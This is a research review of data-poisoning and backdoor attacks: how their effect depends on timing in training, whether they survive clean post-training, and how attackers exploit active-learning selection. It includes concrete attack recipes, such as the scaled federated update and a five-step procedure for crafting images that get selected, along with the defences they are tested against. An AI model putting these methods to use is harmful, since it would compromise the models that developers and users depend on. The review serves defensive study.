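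The defender's measure of steadiness seems to become unreliable in the same conditions. Xu and colleagues repeated the test on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images for each. In one comparison, the least steadily recognized images were the hardest to poison, with a success rate of 25%, compared with 66% for the most steadily recognized ones. The researchers attribute this to underfitting, as the model had learned too little from so few images for its training history to be very informative.

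## Whether manipulation works better early or late in training

Most of the evidence so far suggests that poisoning works better late in training, because less clean training follows it. Early poison might have more influence in one respect, since early data shape the internal features on which a model builds everything it learns later. But later updates change the same parameters, so the effect of early poison might fade before anyone uses the model. Some backdoors have nevertheless survived all the clean training needed to turn a raw language model into a working assistant.

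### Critical learning periods

In animals, temporarily losing sensory input at certain ages can cause permanent harm. If surgeons remove an infant's cataract too late, the child may never see well with that eye, even though the eye works. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto looked for the same effect in neural networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, first released in 2017. They trained image classifiers on blurred photographs for a number of epochs (passes through the training data), then on sharp ones.

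The classifier recovered almost completely if the switch from blurred to sharp photographs came soon enough. After a later switch, its final accuracy stayed below that of a classifier trained only on sharp photographs, even with further training. A period of blur did much less lasting damage if it began late in training.

The kind of damage also mattered. Starting training on upside-down photographs had no lasting effect. These photographs keep the sharp edges and fine textures that blurring removes, so the features a network learns from them remain useful once the photographs are the right way up. Achille and his co-authors also tracked the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's outputs depend on its parameters. It rose quickly early in training and then fell. They argue that the network forms its strong connections during the rise and can't easily rearrange them afterwards.

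This is only indirect evidence about poisoning. The blur affected every photograph, while a poisoner usually controls a small share of the data, so the model still learns ordinary features from the clean majority. A backdoor also works by adding an association, which doesn't require stopping the model from learning anything else. The closest practical case is probably a team that trains its first model on a single bad source, such as a seed set of poor photographs, and then continues training from that model's parameters.

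### How honest updates erase a backdoor

The clearest evidence for overwriting comes from an older experiment on federated learning, which trains one shared model on data that stay on many people's devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random group of participants. Each participant trains it on their own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates into a new shared model.

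*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) measured how long a backdoor lasted when an attacker planted it in different rounds. About 83,000 participants trained a shared model to predict the next word in Reddit posts, with 100 taking part in each round. The attacker controlled one participant in one round. The backdoor made the model complete a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose.

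If $G^t$ is the shared model at round $t$, $L_i^{t+1}$ participant $i$'s version after local training, $n$ the number of participants, $m$ the number taking part in the round and $\eta$ a step size set by the server, the new shared model is

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right).$$

Averaging normally shrinks each participant's update by a factor of $n/\eta$, which was about 100 here. The attacker therefore trains a backdoored model $X$ and submits an update about 100 times as large as the difference between $X$ and the current shared model $G^t$. Averaging shrinks this update to roughly the original difference, so the new shared model ends up close to $X$.

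Backdoors from the very early rounds faded quickly, while those planted after about 90% of training tended to last a long time. (The paper's text puts this point at round 1,000, but a figure caption gives 10,000 rounds of training, so the exact round is unclear.)

Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the honest participants' combined update. Early in training, the model learns the same things from everyone's data, such as frequent words, so the honest updates point in similar directions and add up to a large change. This change overwrites the parameters that hold the backdoor. Near the end of training, the honest updates mostly reflect each person's own habits and largely cancel out.

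Suppose each of 100 honest updates has a shared part, which points the same way in every update, and an individual part of length 1 in a random direction. Averaging the updates leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the individual parts to a combined length of about 0.1. If the shared part has length 1 early in training and almost 0 near the end, the average update is about ten times as long early on.

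Backdoors triggered by a common sentence also tended to fade faster than others planted at the same time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that honest participants had typed similar sentences and so retrained the model on them. This fits the idea that a backdoor lasts longest when clean data contain little that resembles the trigger.

The timing result comes from a single word-prediction backdoor, which the attacker installed by altering the model update directly. Poisoned data alone failed to install a backdoor in one round. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how backdoors fade than about how easily an outsider could plant one. Something roughly similar happens in ordinary training, where the updates from successive batches are also more alike when the model has learned little.

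### Poisoning a language model at three stages

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models across a wide range of sizes. They also tested the effect of timing in pretraining. They took checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a 143,000-batch run, and trained each on ten batches of entirely poisoned text. The backdoor in this text switches the model from English to German.

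The learning rate usually changes during a training run, which could hide the effect of the clean data, so the researchers used Pythia's low learning rate from near the end of its run for all three checkpoints. The attack reached a high success rate at every checkpoint after about four batches, or roughly 4,000 poisoned examples. With each checkpoint's original learning rate, it took about the same number of batches, though the results for the 35,000 checkpoint were noisier because its rate was higher.

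The model learned the backdoor about equally fast a quarter of the way through training and at the very end. But even the earliest checkpoint had been trained on about 73 billion tokens of clean text, so the experiment can't rule out a special period at the very start of training, when a network is still forming its basic features.

The researchers next measured how long the backdoor lasted. They trained the 142,000-batch checkpoint on five poisoned batches, then on clean text for the rest of the original schedule, about 1,000 batches. The success rate fell slowly and roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by a similar amount.

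Poison inserted at the 35,000-batch checkpoint would have been followed by 108,000 clean batches. If the same pattern held, going from 1,000 clean batches to 108,000 would weaken the backdoor about twice as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The real loss could be larger, because the learning rate is higher earlier in the run. Souly and colleagues did not test this, so their finding that timing hardly matters applies to installing a backdoor, not to keeping it.

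The way the backdoor was installed also affected how well it lasted. Starting from the half-way checkpoint, the researchers installed it using three mixtures, which varied in the share of poisoned examples in a batch and how often poisoned batches appeared. All three reached a success rate of nearly 100%, then declined at different speeds over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. One backdoor dropped faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A single measurement soon after poisoning may therefore be a poor predictor of a backdoor's later strength. The researchers tested only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about which kind lasts best.

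### Why an attacker might still choose to be early

Souly and colleagues see an advantage in poisoning early because later clean training makes the backdoor more precise, even though it also weakens the backdoor. They measured precision with near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when an input contains a similar but wrong trigger. Right after poisoning, this accuracy was somewhat lower than before, meaning the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly brought the accuracy back to nearly 100%, while the attack success rate fell much more slowly.

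A defender who tries out suspicious phrases is unlikely to guess the exact trigger but might guess a similar one, which could expose the backdoor if it responds to near misses. After a period of clean training, the defender would need the exact trigger. Ordinary tests wouldn't help much either. On eight standard benchmarks, a Pythia model trained on five poisoned batches and 995 clean ones scored within one percentage point of the clean model.

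The best time to attack therefore depends on the balance between these effects and is probably some way before the end of training. Poisoning the last few batches produces the strongest backdoor but a less precise one, while a backdoor planted in the first few batches has to be strong enough to survive the rest of training. Early poisoning could also do harm sooner if someone uses the model before training is finished.

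### Poison first, last or shuffled in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning offers a cleaner test of order, because the whole dataset is small enough for researchers to rearrange. The Llama backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned examples for it at the start, at the end, or at random positions among the harmless ones. In each case the poisoned examples came with an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, and the model learned to refuse these.

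Poisoned examples worked best overall when they were shuffled into the rest of the training data. This is also the most realistic arrangement, since an outsider who contributes to a dataset rarely controls where the examples end up. Putting the poisoned examples at the end of training worked about as well when there were at least 100 of them, but 20 were too few.

The results for poison at the start are less clear. According to the paper's text, 20 examples are sufficient at the start, but a figure caption describes early poison as "mostly ineffective". The paper does not explain the difference, so the early results deserve less weight than the others. After further fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

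Twenty poisoned examples can work at the start of fine-tuning but fail at the end. Souly and colleagues infer that the clean fine-tuning beforehand makes the backdoor harder to learn. When they used datasets of 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, so that less clean data came before the poison, fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end. They have no good explanation for this and call for further work on it.

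Lowering the learning rate during training can reverse the advantage of late poisoning. The runs above used a constant rate. When the researchers lowered it steadily towards zero, poison at the end became much less effective because the last updates were too small to install the backdoor. Shuffled poison worked about as well as before. Many training runs lower the rate this way, so the end of training may be a poor place for an attacker to put a small number of poisoned examples.

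### Backdoors that a model learns in the first epochs

When poison is present throughout training, a model often learns the backdoor long before it learns the real task. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks separately and tracked the training loss (the model's error) on clean and poisoned images. Under all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs. Under six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

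The likely reason is that the backdoor is easy to learn. To recognise a bird, a model has to learn features that hold across different species, poses and backgrounds, whereas a trigger looks similar each time and is always paired with the same class. The more effective the attack, the faster the loss fell. Li and colleagues argue that this is a built-in weakness of backdoor attacks, because a trigger that is hard to learn would need many more poisoned examples.

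This experiment shows how quickly models learn backdoors. It doesn't show that poisoning works better early in training, because the poisoned images appeared in every epoch. The model had seen 5,000 of them by the end of the first epoch.

A defender can use the difference in speed to look for poisoned images, but Li and colleagues found that simply deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs doesn't work well. Poisoned images have a low loss on average, but the deletion misses some whose loss is still high, and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images left. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, since many clean images also have a low loss after about 20 epochs.

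Their own method first widens the gap between clean and poisoned images. If $\ell$ is the loss on an image and $\gamma$ a threshold, the first stage of training minimises

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell.$$

While the loss is above $\gamma$, this is ordinary training. Once the loss drops below $\gamma$, the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. With their threshold of 0.5, this happens when the model gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. The loss on clean images therefore tends to stay near the threshold, while the loss on many poisoned images falls fast enough to drop below it.

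At the end of this stage, the defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In CIFAR-10 that is 500 images, but 5,000 are poisoned, so most of the poison stays in the training set. The second stage trains normally on the remaining images but increases the loss on the 500. Because the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, unlearning the link between the two on a few images can also remove it for the rest. Li and colleagues report that the method reduced the success of ten attacks to about chance level with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

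The warning sign was weaker for three of the nine attacks. The loss on their poisoned images still fell faster than on clean ones, but it was not close to zero after two epochs. The three were a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern and two attacks that target the model's internal representation, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack.

The method also assumes that the poison rate is much higher than the share of images the defender sets aside. At the rates that are enough to poison a large language model, the lowest-loss 1% of the data would be almost entirely clean, and unlearning it could do more harm than good. In a seed set of 200, 1% is only two examples. The experiments tested neither case, but both suggest that fast learning is most useful as a warning when there is a lot of poison.

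### Whether clean data should come first

If a backdoor and the real task compete early in training, it may help to let the model learn the real task first. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, develop this idea for semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, which it labels itself. They assume that the attacker poisons only the unlabelled images. They cite an earlier finding that attack success rises sharply in the first 5,000 training steps, and argue that the trigger and the image's natural features compete most strongly in this period.

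Their defence therefore changes the start of training. In the first stage, the model learns from the unlabelled images which classes each one does not belong to. Linking a trigger to one class is easy, but learning to exclude every other class takes longer, which gives the model time to learn the natural features. In the second stage, the model returns to guessing the class directly, and the defence blends the unlabelled images with clean labelled ones. The two stages, together with a filter that blurs out noise-like triggers, cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. This figure is for the whole defence, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from protecting the early stage.

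By the same reasoning, a model pretrained on clean data should be harder to backdoor than one trained from scratch. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results offer some support, since training on clean examples before the poisoned ones raised the number of poisoned examples needed. Their Pythia results don't support the prediction, but all three checkpoints had already been trained extensively on clean data, so none was a model starting from scratch.

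Clean pretraining doesn't make a model immune to later manipulation. A few dozen fine-tuning examples gave Llama a backdoor after it had finished pretraining and safety training. The lethal dose conjecture implies that a trustworthy pretrained model may still help a team with little data.

### What survives the later stages of training

Fine-tuning is usually one of several stages that follow pretraining, together called post-training. An attacker who poisons text on the web needs the backdoor to survive post-training, where the developer usually controls the data.

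Souly and colleagues simulated one such stage by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of what the backdoor taught. For Pythia, 2,000 of these examples reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. For a GPT-3.5-turbo model that had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 examples reduced it to below 30%. This test favours the defender, because the corrective data targeted exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted.

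In a more complete test, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out computer tasks by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command chosen by the attacker.

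The post-training had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of good answers, preference training taught it to favour safer answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing tasks correctly. After each stage, the researchers gave the model about 1,000 test requests containing the trigger, 32 times each. They counted the attack on a request as successful if the model produced the harmful command at least once. They tested a rare trigger, which an attacker would have to plant in the agent's input, and an ordinary one that could occur naturally in a user's request.

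For the 4-billion-parameter model and the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, the average success rates over three training runs were:

| Trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean post-training made the backdoor visible here rather than weakening it, probably because the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which users instruct an agent. A developer who tested the model right after pretraining would have seen little of the rare-trigger backdoor.

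Measuring success over 32 attempts suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes the success rates look high. In a single attempt, the final model produced the harmful command 51% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 2% with the rare one. Larger models were more vulnerable. After all three stages, the ordinary trigger succeeded on 13% of requests for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. Results for the middle model ranged from 24% to 84% between training runs, so its average is imprecise.

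This backdoor may have survived clean training, when others did not, because Hu and colleagues used far more poison, roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the final success rate was only 1.4%, in a single training run. The post-training data also contained nothing that directly contradicted the planted behaviour, whereas Souly and colleagues' English answers did. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training can teach an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger in pretraining. They placed the poison at random positions, so the experiment can't show whether the early or the late documents contributed more to the backdoor.

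Late data can also displace facts a model learned early. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, and varied the share of false statements. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55% for every model size.

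Models often kept giving the correct answer for a long stretch of training and then switched quickly to the false one. With only false statements, a clear shift appeared after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. A developer who checked only after the first few hundred steps could have concluded that the false statements were having no effect.

The proportion of false data mattered a great deal here, unlike in the backdoor experiments. True and false statements answered the same questions, so each true statement counteracted the false ones. The training data contained only statements about these facts, which makes the experiment much harsher than a normal update on broad text. Churina and colleagues show that late training can overwrite early knowledge, but their results don't show how well the false answers would persist through later clean training.

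The table brings together the experiments that bear most directly on timing.

| Setting | When the bad data arrived | Immediate effect | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred photographs (Achille, Rovere and Soatto) | First epochs | Model trained without fine detail | Permanent loss of accuracy if the blur lasted long enough |
| Federated word prediction (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | Very early rounds | Backdoor planted in one round | Faded quickly |
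| Federated word prediction (Bagdasaryan and colleagues) | After about 90% of training | Backdoor planted in one round | Lasted a long time |
| Pythia pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | After 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches | High success after about four poisoned batches in each case | Slow decline over about 1,000 clean batches, measured from the last checkpoint |
| Llama fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | Start | Conflicting accounts | Near zero after 100,000 clean examples |
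| Llama fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | End | Strong with 100 poisoned examples, weak with 20 or with a falling learning rate | No later training |
| Agent pretraining, 4-billion-parameter model (Hu and colleagues) | Random positions in pretraining | 30% with the ordinary trigger, 0.4% with the rare one | 93% and 10.5% after clean post-training |
| False facts (Churina and colleagues) | After normal pretraining | 5–9% false answers with 10% false data, over 55% with 90% or more | Not measured under later clean training |

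## Manipulating which examples active learning selects

In the experiments on timing, researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An outsider who targets active learning can usually only add items to the unlabelled pool, where they have no effect until the acquisition function selects them. But if the function favours examples the model is uncertain about, an attacker who can make the model uncertain about an item can make that item more likely to be selected.

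Suppose a pool of 10,000 items contains 50 planted ones, and the team will label 100 items in the next round. Random selection picks 0.5 planted items on average ($50 \times 100 / 10{,}000$), and about 60% of the time it picks none. If every planted item has a higher uncertainty score than every clean one, uncertainty-based selection picks all 50, so they make up half the batch despite being only 0.5% of the pool.

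More generally, if the rule selects a share $S$ of the planted items and a share $b$ of the whole pool, planted items are

$$E = \frac{S}{b}$$

times as common among the selected items as in the pool. Under random selection, $S$ equals $b$ on average, so $E$ is 1. It can never exceed $1/b$, which is 100 in this example. After ten rounds the team has labelled 1,000 items, so the same 50 planted ones are 5% of the total and $E$ has fallen to 10. The attacker's advantage is therefore greatest in the first few batches.

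A backdoor's success depends more on the number of planted items selected for labeling than on their share of the labeled data. Souly and colleagues' formula for fine-tuning gave a 50% success rate with about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000. As a rough illustration, if one item in ten is selected from the pool to make up those 1,000, an attacker who relies on chance would have to plant 170 items to get 17 selected, while one who fully exploits the selection rule would need to plant only 17.

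### Examples on the decision boundary

A classifier is least certain at its decision boundary, where it gives two classes equal probability. *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014) studied an attacker who plants examples there. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017), by a different group, objected that this attacker knew too much, including the true distribution of the data and the exact classifier after every round. The attack also seemed to rely on the annotator mislabelling some of the planted examples.

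Miller, Hu and colleagues therefore tested a version with honest labels on a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The model started with ten labelled examples, and each round it selected one more from a pool of 190 to be labelled. The attacker still knew the current boundary and all the data, and added one new item to the pool each round.

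To make that item, the attacker moved a copy of every available example onto the boundary, where the model is most uncertain, and chose the copy with the lowest expected utility. Expected utility is an estimate of how much probability the retrained model would give to the correct labels of all the examples.

On points drawn from two overlapping clouds, the attack tilted the model's boundary and raised the test error for about the first 15 labels, after which the model recovered. Once the boundary was nearly right, correctly labelled points on that boundary could even help refine it.

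The delay was much longer for telling handwritten 5s from 6s. Some of the planted images looked like one digit on top of the other, and the labels came from another classifier, trained on the whole dataset. A person might have refused to label such images, so the result probably overstates the attack's effect on a team with human annotators.

The researchers defended against the attack by varying the selection rule. With probability $p$, the software chose the item with the highest expected utility, and otherwise the most uncertain one. Under attack, test error fell as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75, while without an attack $p$ made little difference. Purely random selection also resisted the attack, but learned less well than the mixtures. Always choosing the item with the highest expected utility worked well at first but eventually produced a worse decision boundary, because it took too many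 examples from one class.

This test favoured the defence because the attacker looked for the lowest expected utility and the defender for the highest. An attacker who knew about the mixture could search for items that score well under both rules. The attacker also planted only one item per round, so at $p = 0.75$ planted items could receive only about a quarter of the labels.

Choosing some examples at random gives less protection when the pool contains more planted items. In the pool with 50 of them, choosing half of the 100 examples at random gives almost no protection, because all 50 can still fit in the other half. Choosing 75 at random leaves room for only 25, but the rest stay in the pool for the next round. Random choices therefore limit the attacker's share of each batch, but they limit the total only if retraining makes the leftover items look less uncertain or labelling stops before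 they are selected.

### Different images with the same features

An outside attacker is unlikely to know the model's exact decision boundary. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) presents an attack that does not require this knowledge, provided the team builds on a public pretrained model.

Transfer learning reuses a large network trained for another task. A team keeps most of that network's parameters fixed and uses it as a feature extractor, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features. The team then trains only a small classifier, the head, on those features. This suits a team with little data, but if the extractor is public, an attacker can compute the exact features the team's system will use for any image.

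The attacker chooses a single list of features $\mu$ and alters many images so that the extractor $f$ maps all of them close to it. For each image $x$, this means finding the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|f(x+\delta)-\mu\|_2 + \beta\|\delta\|_2.$$

The left-hand term moves the image's features towards $\mu$. The right-hand term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the change small so that the image looks ordinary to an annotator. The attacker does this for images from every class, so a bird, a horse and a dog end up with nearly the same features. Müller and Böttinger set every number in $\mu$ to zero. Clean images very rarely have such features, so the model tends to be uncertain about the altered images from the start.

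Correct labels keep the head uncertain about the planted images. The annotator labels the bird "bird" and the horse "horse", so the head receives the same features with conflicting labels. With ten classes in equal numbers, the best it can do is give each class a probability of 10%, which is the highest possible entropy. Labelling an ordinary image makes a model more certain about similar ones, but here the remaining planted images stay near the top of the ranking after each label.

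The same collision causes the damage, because the head can't learn to distinguish birds from horses when their features are identical. With a one-layer head, these labels may be wasted but do little other harm. Such a head multiplies each feature by a weight, and a training step barely changes a weight whose feature is close to zero. The head would then depend mostly on its clean seed examples. Comparing it with a head trained only on the seed set would test this explanation.

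In the experiments, the head trained on 20 clean examples and then requested 500 labels from a pool containing 500 planted items. The researchers tested two image collections, STL and CIFAR-10, and recorded spoken commands. "Expected by chance" is the share of planted items that would have been selected at random.

| Data and head | Planted items selected | Expected by chance | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
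| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STL, one layer | 100% | 12.6% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| STL, two layers | 86% | 12.6% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one layer | 100% | 1.3% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, two layers | 83.2% | 1.3% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Spoken commands, one layer | 100% | 1.6% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Spoken commands, two layers | 99.8% | 1.6% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

In the STL pool, clean images outnumbered planted ones by about eight to one, yet the one-layer head selected all 500 planted images and no clean ones. Its accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points, by far the largest drop in the table. Adding a second layer cut the drop to 14 points, even though 86% of the planted images were still selected. The models for the other two datasets had low accuracy even without an attack, so they had less to lose. The evidence that the attack controls selection is therefore much more consistent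 than the evidence that it causes accuracy to collapse.

The attack also takes little compute. Each item took one to two minutes on a laptop processor, and the 500 STL images took about 16 hours in total. The attacker needs to know the extractor, but not the head or the acquisition function.

In Müller and Böttinger's tests, retraining the extractor along with the head completely cancelled the attack. A team that is just starting can rarely do this. The image extractor, ResNet50, has more than 25 million parameters, and training them on a few dozen labels would probably make the model memorise those examples. By the time the team has enough labels to retrain it, the attacker may already have used up much of the labelling budget.

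### Backdoor images designed to be selected

The attacks described so far aim at general damage. Zhi and colleagues' attack, ALA, instead uses the selection rule to install a backdoor. They present it as the first attack of its kind, although Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, in *Double-Cross Attacks*, had already designed images containing a trigger so that they would be selected for labelling.

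Zhi and colleagues started with a trained classifier that must adapt to a new kind of image. In the CIFAR-10 version, they distorted each of the 10,000 test images, for instance with blur or noise, until the classifier got it wrong. The team labels 100 images per round for ten rounds. A poison rate of 0.5% means 50 planted images, so the proportions match those in the worked example.

The attacker can read the current model and prepares the planted images as follows:

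1. Rank the incoming images by the model's entropy, from most to least uncertain.
2. Go down the list, look at each image, and keep those that belong to the class the backdoor should produce. Stop at 50.
3. Make 100 variants of each image by adding noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or contrast. Add the trigger to every variant.
4. Keep the variant with the highest entropy, remove its trigger, and use it as the starting point for the next set of variants. Repeat up to 15 times.
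5. Put the best version of each image, with its trigger, into the pool.

If the classes are equally common near the top of the ranking, the attacker has to look through about 500 images to find 50 of the right class. The annotator later labels every planted image correctly, as in any clean-label attack.

The search for variants matters because adding a trigger can change how uncertain the model is about an image. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, averaged over all ten target classes.

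| Acquisition function | Planted images selected in the first round, without search | The same, after 15 rounds of search | Final attack success rate after search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1.6% | 0.8% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 4.6% | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 23.8% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 23.8% | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Under entropy selection, about 45 of the first 100 labels went to planted images, compared with fewer than one under random selection. Five rounds of the search raised the share of planted images selected to 75.4% and the final success rate to 43.6%, and ten more rounds hardly changed the success rate. When the researchers forced all the planted images into the first batch, the backdoor worked 46.0% of the time, so the attack under entropy selection came close to what this poison could achieve.

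The lower figure for margin may be mostly due to the attacker optimising for entropy, which can favour different images. An attacker who knew that the team used margin could instead search for images whose top two classes are nearly tied, so margin may be less safe than it looks here.

Nearly all the selection happened in the first round. Under entropy sampling, the nine later rounds raised the share selected by less than one percentage point. Zhi and colleagues attribute this to retraining, which moves the decision boundary away from where it was when the attacker made the images. A planted image that misses the first batch is therefore unlikely to get into a later one, so mixing in random choices would limit the total selected, though the researchers did not test this.

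The paper's headline figure is a success rate of up to 94%. It comes from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, with 1% poison and the wave trigger. Random selection already gave 84.4% in that setting, so exploiting the acquisition function added only about ten points. The comparison across all the settings, again after 15 rounds of search, is less dramatic:

| Trigger and poison rate | CIFAR-10, entropy / random | Fashion-MNIST, entropy / random | SVHN, entropy / random |
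| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave pattern, 0.5% | 43.7% / 16.4% | 29.0% / 18.1% | 93.0% / 64.6% |
| Wave pattern, 1% | 48.1% / 19.9% | 34.2% / 21.6% | 94.0% / 84.4% |
| Second trigger, 0.5% | 25.0% / 10.8% | 20.2% / 13.3% | 10.0% / 10.0% |
| Second trigger, 1% | 33.8% / 11.5% | 22.4% / 13.3% | 10.1% / 10.1% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the success rate averaged over the twelve settings was about 39% under entropy selection and 25% under random selection. The expected rate for a trigger that does nothing is 10%, since there are ten classes.

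The second trigger is a less visible, localised pattern, and selecting the planted images was not enough to make its backdoor work. On SVHN with 1% poison, entropy selected 62% of the planted images in the first round, but the backdoor did not work at all. It also failed when the researchers forced every planted image into the first batch.

The CIFAR-10 results are more puzzling. With 0.5% poison, forcing the selection of all the images with the second trigger produced a 55.1% success rate. After the search, entropy sampling selected 81% of them, but the success rate was only 25.0%. The search may have made the model more uncertain about these images but also made the trigger harder to learn.

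As with other backdoors, accuracy on clean images stayed about the same with and without the attack.

### How much the attacker has to know

ALA depends on access to the target model. Two equally accurate models can be uncertain about different images. When Zhi and colleagues designed images using one model and added them to another model's pool, the share of those images selected and the backdoor's success both fell to about the level of random selection. This happened both when the models had different architectures and when they differed only in their random starting parameters. Standard methods for making attacks transfer, such as optimising against several models at once, did not help.

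It is hard to say how often an attacker could meet this requirement. Miller, Hu and colleagues point out that learning a private model's boundary between rounds may take a large number of queries in a short time, and more when the inputs have more features. But their later survey with Xiang, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argues that defenders shouldn't rely on keeping a classifier secret. ALA also needs less access than its description suggests, because nearly all the selection happens in the first round. Reading the model once, before the team starts to adapt it, may be enough, and this is easy if the team starts from a public model.

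Müller and Böttinger's attack avoids the problem because its images collide in the shared extractor, regardless of where the head puts its boundary. A recent attack on language-model training data also transfers. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied programs that score instruction-answer pairs and keep only the best for fine-tuning. This is not active learning, since the answers are already written and the selection happens once, but the team still trains on the highest-ranked examples.

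The attacker writes several harmful answers to each instruction, scores them with a copy of the selection program, and submits the highest-scoring one that is still harmful. In the main experiments, the program kept 15% of the data, so poison could become at most $1/0.15$, or 6.67, times as common. One program, DEITA, selected every poisoned record in the insecure code experiment, which made the poison 6.67 times as common. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code in up to 56 of 90 test cases, compared with none for a model trained on clean data.

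In a separate test with false statements, the attacker used an 8-billion-parameter model to design poison for a 32-billion-parameter one, and the poison still became about seven times as common in the selected data. This may be because these programs are meant to measure a text's quality or difficulty, for which different models may give similar scores, whereas an image's entropy depends on the exact position of one model's boundary. ALA's failure to transfer is therefore reassuring about uncertainty-based selection of images by a private model, but not about automatic selection in general.

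### Selecting for variety

K-center greedy is a common acquisition function for selecting a varied batch. It repeatedly takes the item whose features are furthest from those of everything already selected. It should work well against colliding features, because once it has taken one of Müller and Böttinger's planted images, the others have almost the same features and little chance of being selected.

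The same rule could help an attacker who spreads planted items across unusual parts of the feature space, because it selects unusual items. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, note that covering the whole dataset makes a selection more likely to include poison. They also found that selecting the most uncertain examples can help the defender. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 5% poisoned images, this method produced subsets with less than 5% poison.

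This doesn't necessarily contradict ALA, because the models had trained on different data when they scored the images. Zhao and Wressnegger's model had already trained on the poison, and models learn backdoors quickly, so it was confident about images with the trigger. In active learning, the model scores planted images before it has seen the trigger, and the ALA attacker picks images the model is uncertain about. Once the model has learned the trigger from the first batch, it may be confident about the remaining planted images too, which could be another reason why ALA gained so little after the first round.

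Even on poisoned data that the model had already learned, an entropy score from a single epoch was unreliable. The share of poison in the selected subset varied a lot from one epoch to the next, often rising towards the end of training. Adding up the scores over many epochs made the selection much more stable and almost free of poison. The method needs labels for all the data, so an active learning team could apply it only to examples it has already labelled.

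Some selection rules combine uncertainty with variety. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) splits the batch equally between the examples the model is least sure of and those it is most sure of. This was about 6% more accurate than core-set selection, which chooses examples for coverage. The paper mentions poisoning as a possible weakness of active learning, but its comparisons measure accuracy. An attacker who planted examples the model is unsure of could still compete for half the batch, or up to 50 places in a batch of 100.

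### What randomness and agreement cost

Random selection removes the attacker's advantage, but it also gives up the reduction in labeling that active learning is meant to provide. In Settles' newsgroup example, random selection was eight percentage points less accurate than active learning.

Random selection reduced accuracy much less, if at all, in Zhi and colleagues' experiments. With the wave trigger and 0.5% poison, it gave 57.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images of the new kind, compared with 55.2% for entropy selection. Random selection was about two points worse on Fashion-MNIST, and there was no difference on SVHN. The original model had misclassified every image in these pools, so it could learn something even from images chosen at random. Active selection would probably have a greater advantage in a pool full of easy images. A team could measure the difference on its own data before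 deciding how many examples to choose at random for labelling.

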